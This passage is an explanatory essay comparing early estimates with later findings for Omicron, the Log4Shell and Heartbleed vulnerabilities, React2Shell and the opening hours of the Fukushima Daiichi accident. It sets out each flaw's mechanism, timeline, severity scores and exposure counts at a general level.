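Putting the first figure, 41-fold, into the same formula gives about 23 percent and 66 percent. The revision nearly halved that figure but changed the predicted protection by only 11 or 12 percentage points and left the practical advice unchanged.

The prediction for severe disease was weaker because few people in the vaccine trials had become severely ill. Cele, Jackson and colleagues (2021) kept the 35 percent figure but left out the figures for severe disease in *Omicron extensively but incompletely escapes Pfizer BNT162b2 neutralization*, the version published in *Nature* on December 23. They noted that their predictions for symptomatic infection were similar to early British data on the vaccine's effectiveness.

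Laboratory results alone would have been unreliable for predicting reinfections. Pulliam and colleagues point out that Beta and Delta had also resisted antibodies in the laboratory, yet South Africa's records showed no rise in the risk of reinfection with either. For Omicron, laboratory tests showed resistance to antibodies and the records also showed a higher risk of reinfection.

### How ill it made people

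On December 7, Sigal told *The New York Times* that he expected "a lot of infection" but was not sure it would lead to "systems collapsing" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2021). He called this a guess. A week later, South African researchers reported on the first three weeks of the outbreak in Gauteng, using records from the health insurer Discovery Health. They found weaker vaccine protection but fewer people in hospital (CIDRAP, *South Africa Omicron study finds drop in vaccine protection, fewer hospitalized*).

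The reports from South Africa were encouraging, but three weeks is a short time to judge severity. If infections double every three days, about 80 percent of infections so far are less than a week old, and most of the people who will need hospital care have not yet been admitted. The early cases were also mostly in young adults.

Immunity caused a more lasting problem. Suppose that, with either variant, 2 percent of people go to hospital after a first infection and 0.5 percent after a reinfection. If 10 percent of Delta cases are reinfections, 1.85 percent of Delta cases go to hospital. If immune escape means that half of Omicron cases are reinfections, 1.25 percent of Omicron cases do. Omicron then looks about a third milder, although it is as dangerous as Delta to any given person. Researchers can adjust for earlier infections only if someone recorded them, and many in South Africa had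 gone undetected. Cele and colleagues thought existing immunity might be an important reason why South Africa had fewer patients in intensive care and on ventilators than in earlier waves.

The British conclusion about severity changed within a week. When *Report 49* appeared on December 16, the hospital data were incomplete. Avian Flu Diary's blog post *Report 49* (2021) interpreted it as suggesting at best a limited change in severity from Delta. On December 20, Ferguson and colleagues added a warning that the raw ratios of hospitalizations to cases could not be used on their own to judge severity, because Omicron and Delta patients differed in age. Two days later, with more hospital records, the same team reported that people with Omicron were less likely to be admitted than people with Delta. The estimated reduction was larger for overnight stays than for hospital visits of any kind.

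The first report found "no clear sign that it is milder," but the data available in mid-December could not support the claim that Omicron was not milder. Someone who read only that report could easily have confused the two. Larger studies in South Africa and England later confirmed Omicron's lower risk of hospital admission after adjusting for age and vaccination.

Despite that lower risk, an Omicron wave in Hong Kong killed thousands of people within a few months in early 2022. The wave was caused mainly by BA.2, a close relative of the lineage first found in Gauteng. Hong Kong had kept the virus largely out for two years, so few people there had immunity from infection, and many of its oldest residents were unvaccinated. Most of those who died were old, and most had not been fully vaccinated. A government that had relied on South Africa's hospital figures without comparing the two populations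 would have badly underestimated the danger.

### Projections for England

Ministers needed estimates before the severity studies were ready. England had confirmed its first Omicron cases on November 27 and had more than 100 by December 3. In December, modelers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios running to April 2022 in *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England*. The scenarios took into account that 81 percent of people aged 12 and over had had two vaccine doses and that England had already been through three large waves.

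The modelers did not know how much immunity Omicron evaded, so they modeled a low-escape scenario, in which neutralization was 5.1 times weaker against Omicron than against Delta, and a high-escape scenario, in which it was 12.8 times weaker. They also varied how well boosters worked. Muik and colleagues later published a result that fell between the two escape values. After two doses, neutralization was about ten times weaker against Omicron than against Delta.

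For each scenario, the modelers then set Omicron's inherent transmissibility so that the model reproduced the growth seen in English S-gene data. If they assumed more immune escape, they needed a less transmissible virus to match that growth. Nobody could therefore tell from the December case numbers which scenario was right, even though the scenarios led to different numbers of hospital patients later in the winter.

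The modellers had no reliable measurement of Omicron's severity, and their main scenarios assumed that it was as severe as Delta. In the most pessimistic of these, daily hospital admissions rose well above the previous winter's peak. Actual admissions in January 2022 stayed well below that peak.

The assumption about severity probably explains much of the gap. If an infection is half as likely to put someone in hospital, admissions are halved, whatever the modelers assume about immune escape. But England also sped up its booster campaign in December, and many people reduced their contacts before Christmas without being ordered to, so the gap doesn't measure how much milder Omicron was.

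## Log4Shell: the first ten days, December 2021

People write software, so once someone points out a flaw, other engineers can read the code and see how the flaw works. They did this very quickly with Log4Shell, which became public on December 9, 2021. Finding the computers that contained the faulty code took months, and nobody has established how much harm attackers did by exploiting the flaw. The fullest account is *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up on President Biden's orders to study major cyber incidents. The Board approached nearly 80 organizations and individuals.

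### How a logged message could run code

Most programs keep a log, a record of events that engineers consult when something breaks. An online shop's log might record each visitor's browser, each failed login and each error. Developers who write in Java, a common programming language, often handle logging with Log4j, a free library of ready-made code that they build into their programs. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit.

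Log4j can also add information to a message. A developer puts a specially marked placeholder in the text, and Log4j replaces it with, say, the version of Java in use. In July 2013, Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a contributor's proposal for a new kind of placeholder that looks up information through a Java feature called JNDI. The lookup can query a directory on another computer, and the reply can cause Java to load and run code.

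Log4j acted on placeholders anywhere in a message, including in text that came from strangers. Suppose the shop logs the browser name that each visitor's computer sends. An attacker can instead send a placeholder that points to a directory they control. When the shop's server writes the log entry, Log4j contacts that directory, and the server fetches the attacker's code and runs it with the same permissions as the shop's software. The attacker needs no password, and nobody at the shop has to click on anything.

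Security specialists give each publicly known flaw a number in a shared catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. Specialists also rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a victim's cooperation, and how much damage it can do to the system. Analysts at NIST, the US standards agency, gave Log4Shell the maximum score, 10.0.

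A score of 10.0 means that an attacker can easily take over a computer that has the flaw. It does not depend on how many computers have the flaw or how many attackers will try to use it. The score is therefore mostly a judgment about how the flaw works, although many organizations used it that December to estimate their own risk.

### From a private report to an emergency directive

On November 24, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw, the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration. The volunteers fixing Log4j therefore learned the mechanism from the first message. Earlier research had also made the mechanism easier to recognize. At the 2016 Black Hat security conference, two researchers had shown how an attacker could use JNDI to run code (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, *The Race to the Vulnerable*, 2022). The new discovery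 was that a log message could trigger the same attack.

| Date | Event | Days from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw privately | −15 |
| November 29 | Apache reviews a fix in publicly visible code | −10 |
| December 6 | Apache marks a trial version containing the fix | −3 |
| December 9 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| December 10 | Apache releases version 2.15.0, and NIST scores the flaw 10.0 | 1 |
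| December 13 | CISA starts a public list of affected products | 4 |
| December 17 | CISA issues an emergency directive | 8 |

Under a directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of US civilian government networks, civilian federal agencies had two weeks to deal with the Log4j flaws.

Log4j is open source, so anyone could read the volunteers' fix as they worked on it. The trial version came with no security warning. On December 9, the Alibaba engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, where the security company BoundaryX had posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. The post analyzed the trial version, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the fix, but could not verify this.

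Log4Shell was thus a *zero-day vulnerability*, a flaw that outsiders knew about before its maintainers had issued a fix. It was less clear how long outsiders had known. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, dated the first attack it saw to December 1, and the network company Cisco dated its first to December 2. On those dates, attackers would have had more than a week's head start. The Board later reported that the company that had seen the earliest activity thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration. After examining classified and public information, the Board found no other evidence that anyone had used the flaw before December 9.

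### Further flaws, and a score that changed

Once the flaw was public, researchers examined Log4j and found more problems. Apache had to release three more versions before the end of the month.

| Flaw | Apache's announcement | Fixed in version | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell) | December 10 | 2.15.0 | 10.0 |
| CVE-2021-45046 | December 14 | 2.16.0 | 3.7, later 9.0 |
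| CVE-2021-45105 | December 18 | 2.17.0 | 5.9 |
| CVE-2021-44832 | December 28 | 2.17.1 | 6.6 |

The second flaw existed because the first repair was incomplete under certain non-default settings. At the time, Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* described it as a way to cause denial of service, meaning to make a server crash or stop responding. That alone does not let an attacker steal data or take control, and the initial severity score was a low 3.7 out of 10. An update to The Hacker News' *Second Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) reported the later finding that attackers could also extract information and, in some environments, run code remotely. NIST raised the score from 3.7 to 9.0 on December 21, according to SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability*. The current entry in Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* also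 gives 9.0, which is below 10 because the entry still classes the attack as complex.

The official severity score of the second flaw was badly wrong for a week. A manager whose staff had spent the weekend installing version 2.15.0 could have read on December 14 that the remaining problem was minor and reasonably put off the next update until January. The Board's chronology leaves out this mistake. It lists the second flaw under December 14 as one that lets attackers run code remotely, although Apache was not yet describing it that way.

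The third and fourth flaws were less serious. The Apache Software Foundation rated the third as a moderate denial-of-service problem, according to a copy of its security page in The Mail Archive, and gave the fourth a medium score because an attacker would first need extensive access to the system.

The original explanation of Log4Shell remained correct throughout, but the volunteers wrongly thought their repair had blocked every way to achieve the same result. One working demonstration can prove that an attack exists, but to show that a repair is complete, engineers have to consider every way others might have configured the software.

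### Finding the copies

Apache had no list of Log4j's users, since anyone can download the library without registering. According to the Board, Log4j was the 252nd most downloaded Java component in the autumn of 2021, with 28.6 million downloads in three months. Developers had also built it into thousands of other packages, which other developers had built into theirs. A hospital might run an appointment system that includes a reporting tool built with Log4j, and nobody at the hospital would have a reason to know.

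The quickest measure of the flaw's reach came from Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, where software can trace which packages depend on which. Google estimated that the flaw affected about 17,000 packages, or 4 percent of the collection, as Hiesgen and colleagues report. But BestHub's *How Deep Is the Log4j Vulnerability in Maven Central?* gives 35,863 packages, or more than 8 percent, as of December 16. Both figures are compared with the same 2 percent average for a typical flaw, so they probably come from two versions of one analysis, and the lower one is a correction. If so, an automatic count of public data in the first week was about double the correct number. Even a correct count would have covered only published packages, so it would have missed many commercial products, and it could not have shown where anyone had installed the software.

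The Board wrote that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected. Like the 40,000 tubs in the dairy example, this was an upper limit, and it didn't help defenders decide which machines to fix first. CISA's December 13 list was more useful because it named vulnerable products, so an organization could look up the software it knew it owned. Outside researchers could also submit additions.

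Many organizations did not know what software they had. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, would in theory have solved this problem, but the Board spoke to groups representing organizations that used such lists, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers. Scanning the internet from outside, which had worked well for Heartbleed in 2014, was less informative for Log4j because the right test message depends on what each application logs, and many copies were on internal machines that an outside scan could not reach.

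### Counting attempts

The first evidence about the flaw's consequences was a flood of hostile-looking messages. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing about 400 attempts a second (1.44 million an hour) to exploit it, a widely quoted figure.

*Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) reports that Cloudflare blocked an average of 19,042.5 requests a minute between December 10 and 13, for a total of 27,421,200 over the four days. That rate would produce exactly this total in one day and almost 110 million in four, so either the rate or the total is wrong by a factor of four. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* puts the worldwide number of attempts in the first 72 hours at nearly one million, which Cloudflare alone would have seen in about 42 minutes at its later rate. Each security company counts only the attempts that reach its own customers.

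Many of the messages came from researchers and security firms checking whether servers were vulnerable. A researcher sends a server the same kind of placeholder that an attacker would, then waits to see whether the server contacts the researcher's directory. That directory only records the contact, while an attacker's sends back harmful code. Anyone looking only at the incoming message cannot tell whether it came from a researcher or an attacker. Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, judged that about 57 percent of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources. A different company told the Board that many of the early attempts came from known security firms and researchers.

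Hiesgen and colleagues studied the traffic with four blocks of internet addresses, one in the United States and three in Europe. No services ran at these addresses, so nobody had an ordinary reason to contact them. During December and January, the team recorded attempts from 2,023 sources, only 384 of which were seen on both continents. On December 19 and 20, the American block received more than 40,000 attempts a day, 80 percent of them from a single address in Russia. On a chart, the traffic from this one machine looks like a worldwide surge. The team could not tell whether many of the other sources were harmless or malicious.

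The Record's *Most attackers lose interest in Log4Shell* (2022) quotes a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, who said the spike in attempts lasted about three weeks before attackers and researchers lost interest.

### The warnings and the outcome

On December 13, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told industry leaders that the flaw was one of the most serious she had seen in her career, "if not the most serious." The security company Check Point called the potential for damage incalculable.

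Seven months later, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used Log4j. It found, "somewhat surprisingly," that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. Criminals still used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's servers, and one security company investigated several ransomware attacks involving the flaw between January and March 2022. Check Point also saw hackers working for governments use it. CISA ranked Log4Shell among the most routinely exploited flaws of 2021 based on its exploitation in December alone.

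*Log4Shell*, a January 2022 assessment by the security company Sophos, credits defenders with the mild outcome. The largest cloud services and software makers acted as soon as the details were clear, and one executive told the Board that nobody in the industry slept that first weekend. If that is right, the warnings helped prevent the harm they described, and the mild outcome doesn't prove they were exaggerated. The Omicron projections are hard to judge for a similar reason, because England ran a booster campaign in December 2021.

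Fast repairs cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the faulty code remained in place. Sophos found no change in the number of vulnerable Java files on the computers it protected. Between February 4 and March 10, 2022, 41 percent of Log4j downloads from Maven Central were still versions older than the first fix, according to Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022). The defense probably worked by protecting large internet-facing services and filtering out hostile messages, which gave everyone else more time.

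Another reason is that experts overestimated how easily attackers could use the flaw on a large scale. Sophos points out that an attack has to fit the application that contains Log4j. Attackers automated their attacks on VMware Horizon, a remote desktop product that many organizations run on the open internet. But to attack an obscure program with a few hundred users, someone first has to discover that it contains Log4j and then find out which text it logs. Although the flaw was simple to exploit in any one suitable program, and Log4j was in a huge number of programs, attackers could not necessarily break into all of them at once.

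Many break-ins may also have gone undetected or unreported. Some intruders may have entered in December and waited, as Sophos had seen Iranian and North Korean hackers do with earlier flaws. Many organizations collected no information on Log4j attacks, and most of those that did had no duty to report them. The Board warned that there was no authoritative source on exploitation. Sophos had better data than most. By early January it had found only a handful of attempted intrusions through Log4j among the customers of its monitoring service, but organizations that pay for such a service are likely to be better defended than average.

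Hidden break-ins could mean there was more ordinary crime and espionage than was known, but they are a weaker explanation for the absence of a disaster, since a long power cut or a string of closed hospitals would have been hard to keep quiet. American intelligence agencies also told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its findings. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the worst outcomes had not happened by July 2022. The claim that exploitation was lower than predicted is less certain, because nobody had measured exploitation and the Board cites no numerical forecast. Easterly's remark was about how serious the flaw was, and it could be true even if few attackers had exploited it.

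### The cost, and the copies still in use

The hours defenders spent were easier to count than successful attacks. One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than sixteen years of work for one person. At many organizations, the response lasted weeks or months and delayed other important work, including fixing other flaws. Part of the effort was needed because organizations that couldn't tell where they had Log4j had to search everywhere.

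The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2025, nearly four years after the fix, about 40 million of the nearly 300 million Log4j downloads from Maven Central, or 13 percent, still contained the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it has the figures first-hand. The share had fallen from 41 percent in early 2022. But downloads don't measure how many running systems are vulnerable, because an automated tool may fetch the same file every time it rebuilds a program, and a server that someone installed in 2020 and forgot adds nothing to the total.

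Contrast Security, which monitors running applications, came closer to measuring copies in use. In late 2024, it found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12 percent of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. It also reported an average of more than two successful attacks a month on unprotected applications. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its customers' applications are not a random sample.

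Attempts to exploit Log4Shell have also continued. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports 704,407 connections carrying an attempt to 209 unused addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. The busiest year was 2023, followed by 2025, but most of the traffic in both years came from a few sources. Six addresses registered in Poland produced 95 percent of it in 2023, and 24 in Germany produced almost 99 percent in 2025, so the high totals are weak evidence of a growing threat. No services ran at the Indian addresses, so none of these attempts could have succeeded.

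## Heartbleed: counting vulnerable servers by scanning, April 2014

Heartbleed became public on April 7, 2014. Anyone could test a server for it from outside without doing harm. Within two days, researchers had measured how many popular websites were still vulnerable, but nobody measured how many had been vulnerable at the start.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt HTTPS connections. To check that a connection is still open, one computer can send the other a "heartbeat," a short piece of data with a number for its length, and the other sends the data back. OpenSSL versions released from March 2012 onward did not check that number against the data's actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive the byte followed by almost 64 KB of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, such as other visitors' passwords.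 Attackers could not choose which part of the memory they got, but they could repeat the request as often as they liked.

Researchers understood how the flaw worked before the public heard of it. Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on April 2. The fix was a simple check of the stated length.

### Estimating how many sites were vulnerable

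Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, collected the early estimates and added their own scans from the University of Michigan.

| Estimate | Time since disclosure | What it covers | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codenomicon's guess | early | all HTTPS sites, before repairs | 66% |
| Al-Bassam's scan | 22 hours | HTTPS sites among the 10,000 most popular | 15% |
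| Michigan scan | 48 hours | HTTPS sites among the million most popular | 11% |
| Michigan scan | 48 hours | all public HTTPS servers, from a 1% sample | 6% |
| Michigan reconstruction | months | HTTPS sites among the top million, before repairs | 24–55% |

Codenomicon's 66 percent figure was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, two web server programs that usually rely on OpenSSL. It probably overstated the share of servers that were vulnerable, because some operators used an older OpenSSL without the flaw, had switched heartbeats off, or handled encryption on separate equipment.

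Mustafa Al-Bassam found that 630 of the top 10,000 sites were vulnerable. Only 4,317 of the 10,000 supported HTTPS and could have had the flaw, so about 15 percent of those were vulnerable.

By then, it was too late to measure directly what share of servers had originally been vulnerable. A scan shows a server's condition at the moment of the scan, and only five of the 100 most popular sites were still vulnerable when Al-Bassam finished. There was little earlier data because hardly anyone had paid attention to heartbeats before April 7. For the top 100, the Michigan team combined press releases, news reports and Al-Bassam's results, and concluded that at least 44 had been vulnerable.

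The team worked out an upper and a lower bound for the top million sites. Two days after disclosure, 60 percent of HTTPS sites still supported heartbeats, and 91 percent of those ran web server software known to be affected. Counting all of these as initially vulnerable gives the upper bound, 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55 percent. This assumes that operators installed the repaired version, which still supports heartbeats, instead of removing the feature. Removing it took more work because it meant rebuilding OpenSSL, but Google and Akamai did so, and any other site that did the same is missing from the 60 percent.

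The lower bound came from a monthly survey of popular sites taken before the disclosure. Because the survey had not recorded heartbeats, the estimate used support for two newer versions of the encryption protocol, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the flaw. Of 171,608 sites, 32.6 percent supported at least one of these versions, and 72.7 percent of those ran affected server software, which gives a lower bound of 23.7 percent of the surveyed sites.

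The scans could easily mislead someone who wanted to know how many passwords were at risk. A site repaired on April 8 counted as safe on April 9, even though anyone could have extracted data from its memory for up to two years. The Michigan team found 11 percent of sites vulnerable, but two to five times that share had been exposed at some point.

### The scanner's own mistake

The Michigan probe was a heartbeat message with no data and a stated length of zero. A correct server discards such a message, but a vulnerable one sends back a little random filler, so the probe revealed the flaw without reading any private memory.

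However, the scanner labeled every server safe until a test showed otherwise, so a server stayed "safe" even if its test timed out and gave no result. Durumeric and colleagues estimated the resulting error by comparing two full scans of the internet. Of the servers they compared, 6.5 percent had looked safe on April 24 and vulnerable on May 1. Since operators don't undo repairs, the April result must have been wrong. In the May scan, the program also tried to fetch each server's home page after the heartbeat test, so a fetched page proved that the test had finished. The fetch failed for 24 percent of servers, and 44 percent of those were labeled safe, so at most 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong.

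Correcting for a false-negative rate of 6.5 to 10.5 percent would raise the first scan's figure from 11 percent to about 12 percent, which hardly matters. The team could make this correction because the timeouts were not concentrated in any one part of the internet. It could not do the same for two kinds of email server, and it discarded those results because the scans were seriously flawed.

### Could attackers steal the keys?

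A website uses its private key to prove its identity to browsers. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the site even after the operator fixes OpenSSL, so the operator must also get a new key and certificate and revoke the old certificate. The most important open question in the first week was whether Heartbleed exposed these keys.

Cloudflare had received early warning and tested the attack on its own software. On April 11, in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), it wrote that stealing a key was very hard at best and might be impossible. Its engineers reasoned that Heartbleed was unlikely to reach the key, because a server loads its key at startup, low in memory, and Heartbleed reads only upward from wherever the incoming message is stored. They had searched gigabytes of leaked memory without finding a key. There were already reports of a key stolen from an Apache server, but only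 on the first request after a restart, which Cloudflare considered a rare exception.

Cloudflare had begun replacing its customers' keys. To check its own result, it put a deliberately vulnerable server online and invited the public to steal the key. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, submitted the first valid answer at 4:22 p.m. Pacific time the same day, according to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*. He had sent at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cybersecurity center followed 50 minutes later, after sending about 100,000. Cloudflare says the first solution took roughly nine hours, while SC Magazine's *The Heartbleed bug works and could be a scapegoat for older breaches* says 11. Indutny's answer came 11 hours after the time stamp on Cloudflare's original post, so the two may have counted from different starting times. His answer showed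 that the key could be stolen, a little over four days after the bug was disclosed.

A restart of the challenge server that afternoon may have helped expose the key, but Cloudflare later found a more general cause. The private key depends on two secret prime numbers whose product is public, so anyone who finds one can calculate the other. Cloudflare's *Searching for The Prime Suspect* shows that OpenSSL left copies of both primes in many places in memory as it handled traffic. The engineers had been right about where the key was first stored but had overlooked these copies. *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that a leak was much less likely on the company's test machine, which had served few visitors, than on the busy challenge server. Cloudflare now estimated that a dedicated attacker could get a key within two hours.

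### Looking for earlier attacks

OpenSSL did not log heartbeats, so a server's owner had no record of an attack. But a few institutions had stored complete copies of their network traffic for other reasons. Durumeric and colleagues searched recordings from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, two other research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before April 7. The first one they found came from the University of Latvia on April 8, 21.5 hours after the disclosure.

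This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods. It is much weaker evidence that no spy agency was targeting a few dozen banks or email providers, since such an attacker would have had no reason to touch these networks. The recordings also have long gaps. Berkeley's cover about five of the nearly 25 months between the flawed release and the disclosure, and the other three networks had no recordings from before November 2013.

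### Repairs

The most popular sites reacted fastest. The top million took longer, with the vulnerable share of HTTPS sites falling from 11.5 percent on April 9 to 3.1 percent on June 4, mostly in the first two weeks. Two days after the disclosure, ten networks held more than half of all vulnerable servers. When several of them made repairs on April 22 and 23, the vulnerable share across the whole internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in one day.

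Few operators replaced their keys. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues found in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) that after three weeks, 73 percent of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and 87 percent had not been revoked. Only 10 percent of the sites that the Michigan team found vulnerable on April 9 replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

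The scans recorded the addresses of vulnerable servers as well as their number, so the Michigan team could email the operators. It emailed a random half of its contacts on April 28 and the other half on May 7. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group had begun repairs, compared with 26.8 percent of the second group, which had not yet been emailed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, but several had missed the vulnerable machines or did not control them.

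A comparable mailing would have been much harder for Log4Shell, since no single probe could find every copy of Log4j inside other products. Heartbleed was in the part of a server that responds to anyone who connects, so one standard message could detect it on web servers, printers, firewalls and security cameras. Embedded devices made up 56 percent of the vulnerable machines found in the April 24 scan. Heartbleed attacks were harder to detect afterward, however, because they left no trace on the server, while a Log4Shell attack often leaves its text in the log.

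### React2Shell, December 2025

Anyone could test a server from outside for the React2Shell flaw, so vulnerable servers should have been easy to count. React is a library for building websites, and some of its components run on the server, where they rebuild data structures from messages sent by visitors' browsers. The vulnerable versions did not check which properties a message could refer to, so an attacker could use a single request to direct the server to JavaScript's built-in function for turning text into running code. Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on November 29, 2025, and Meta disclosed it and released a fix on December 3.

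Attackers moved quickly, but how quickly depends on what counts as an attack. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts within hours, and Amazon made a similar claim about two Chinese hacking groups. But the security company VulnCheck found that almost all the attack code circulating publicly that day was useless and AI-generated. Miggo's *Red herrings and AI slop* describes how the repair had added to the confusion, because its change of about 700 lines mixed the real fix with unrelated edits and led researchers to the wrong parts of the code.

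Working code appeared on December 4, and Rapid7 had confirmed that it worked by 4:30 p.m. Eastern time (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). Just under three hours later, sensors in India recorded their first attack, according to Singh, Yadav and colleagues' *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026). The researchers counted only requests with all the elements of the working attack, so their count would leave out the broken attempts that may account for much of the first day's activity. The sensors covered only 635 addresses, so they could also have missed attacks on chosen targets.

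The first exposure counts for React2Shell were much worse than Heartbleed's. Jacobson's *CVE-2025-55182* repeated an early estimate of more than 12 million potentially vulnerable websites. Censys, which catalogs internet-facing machines, counted 2.15 million services that "may be affected," judging by the software they appeared to use. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans for security flaws, found just over 77,000 vulnerable addresses, and that figure had dropped to 29,000 by December 7, 2025, according to CyberInsider's *React2Shell exploitation explodes as botnets now join the fray*.

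Operators seemed to have repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in a few days. Then Shadowserver improved its scan, and on December 8 it found more than 165,000 addresses hosting 644,000 domains, as Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* reports. Some of the earlier drop was probably real, but the old scan had missed too many servers to show how much. Scans could also overcount. Davidson's site, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, cautions that some hosting providers had protected their customers' running software, so a server could have a vulnerable version and still be safe.

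Like Heartbleed, React2Shell could be probed from outside, but a good probe took longer to develop. The Heartbleed scanner's error required a correction of about a tenth, while Shadowserver's React2Shell count rose to more than double its first figure and almost six times its lowest. A government that used the December 7 count to set priorities would have thought the problem was nearly under control.

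Counts of confirmed break-ins gave little help in judging the harm, because they included only break-ins that someone had noticed. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 50 compromised organizations by December 12. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a server in Japan where intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the afternoon of December 5. Several other groups broke in over the next two days and added back doors. The owner found out on the evening of December 7, after another intruder replaced the website with a warning to fix the flaw immediately and a user reported it.

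## Fukushima Daiichi: judging three reactors without working instruments

A researcher in Michigan could test servers anywhere in the world for Heartbleed, but engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 could not find out how much water was in the reactors close to them. They knew from decades of research in their profession how a reactor core melts, but not whether it was happening, in which reactors, or how far it had gone. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, took two months to confirm the first meltdown publicly.

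### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

A reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop the splitting within seconds, but the leftover fragments are radioactive and keep producing heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and a few hours later it is still about 1 percent. In Unit 1, the plant's smallest reactor, 1 percent was about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

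Without cooling, the water level drops until the top of the fuel sticks out into steam. The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, and hot zirconium reacts with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, and produces hydrogen, which can explode if it leaks out and mixes with air. The tubes swell and burst, releasing the radioactive gases inside them. If the temperature keeps rising, the cladding and then the fuel melt. The molten mass can burn through the steel reactor vessel and fall to the floor of the containment, the sealed structure around it.

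### What the tsunami disabled

Units 1, 2 and 3 were running on March 11, 2011. Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut for inspection, and workers had moved Unit 4's fuel to its spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water that cools used fuel and blocks its radiation. The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and cut the plant off from the power grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency generators started.

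About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. Units 1 and 2 lost all power, including power for their instruments. Unit 3 kept its batteries, so its operators could still read the main gauges and run some of the cooling. The emergency manuals assumed that operators could read their control panels, according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee. Staff collected batteries from contractors' offices and buses to get the water gauges for Units 1 and 2 working again.

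The table is based on the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), which gives times in hours since the earthquake. They are converted here to local time.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective cooling ended | March 11, about 3:40 p.m. | March 14, about 1:30 p.m. | March 13, about 2:45 a.m. |
| Core damage, as later estimated | March 11, 6:45 to 9:45 p.m. | March 14, 5:45 p.m., to March 15, 3:45 a.m. | March 13, 2:45 to 6:45 a.m. |
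| Emergency water injection began | March 12, 5:46 a.m. | March 14, evening | March 13, 9:25 a.m. |
| Hydrogen explosion | March 12, 3:36 p.m. | none | March 14, 11:01 a.m. |

### Unit 1: a cooling system that had switched itself off

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of cold water, condenses and runs back into the reactor. It needs no pump, so it can work without power if its valves are open. But a safety circuit was designed to close the valves if a pipe burst or if the circuit itself lost power. When the tsunami cut that power, the valves closed completely or almost completely.

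Nobody at the plant or at TEPCO's headquarters thought of this at first. The operators had been opening and closing one valve to control the cooling, and they couldn't remember whether it was open or closed when the power went out. None of them had run the condenser before that day. Older colleagues had told some of them that a working condenser blows steam out of two vents in the building's west wall with a roar, but nobody went to look.

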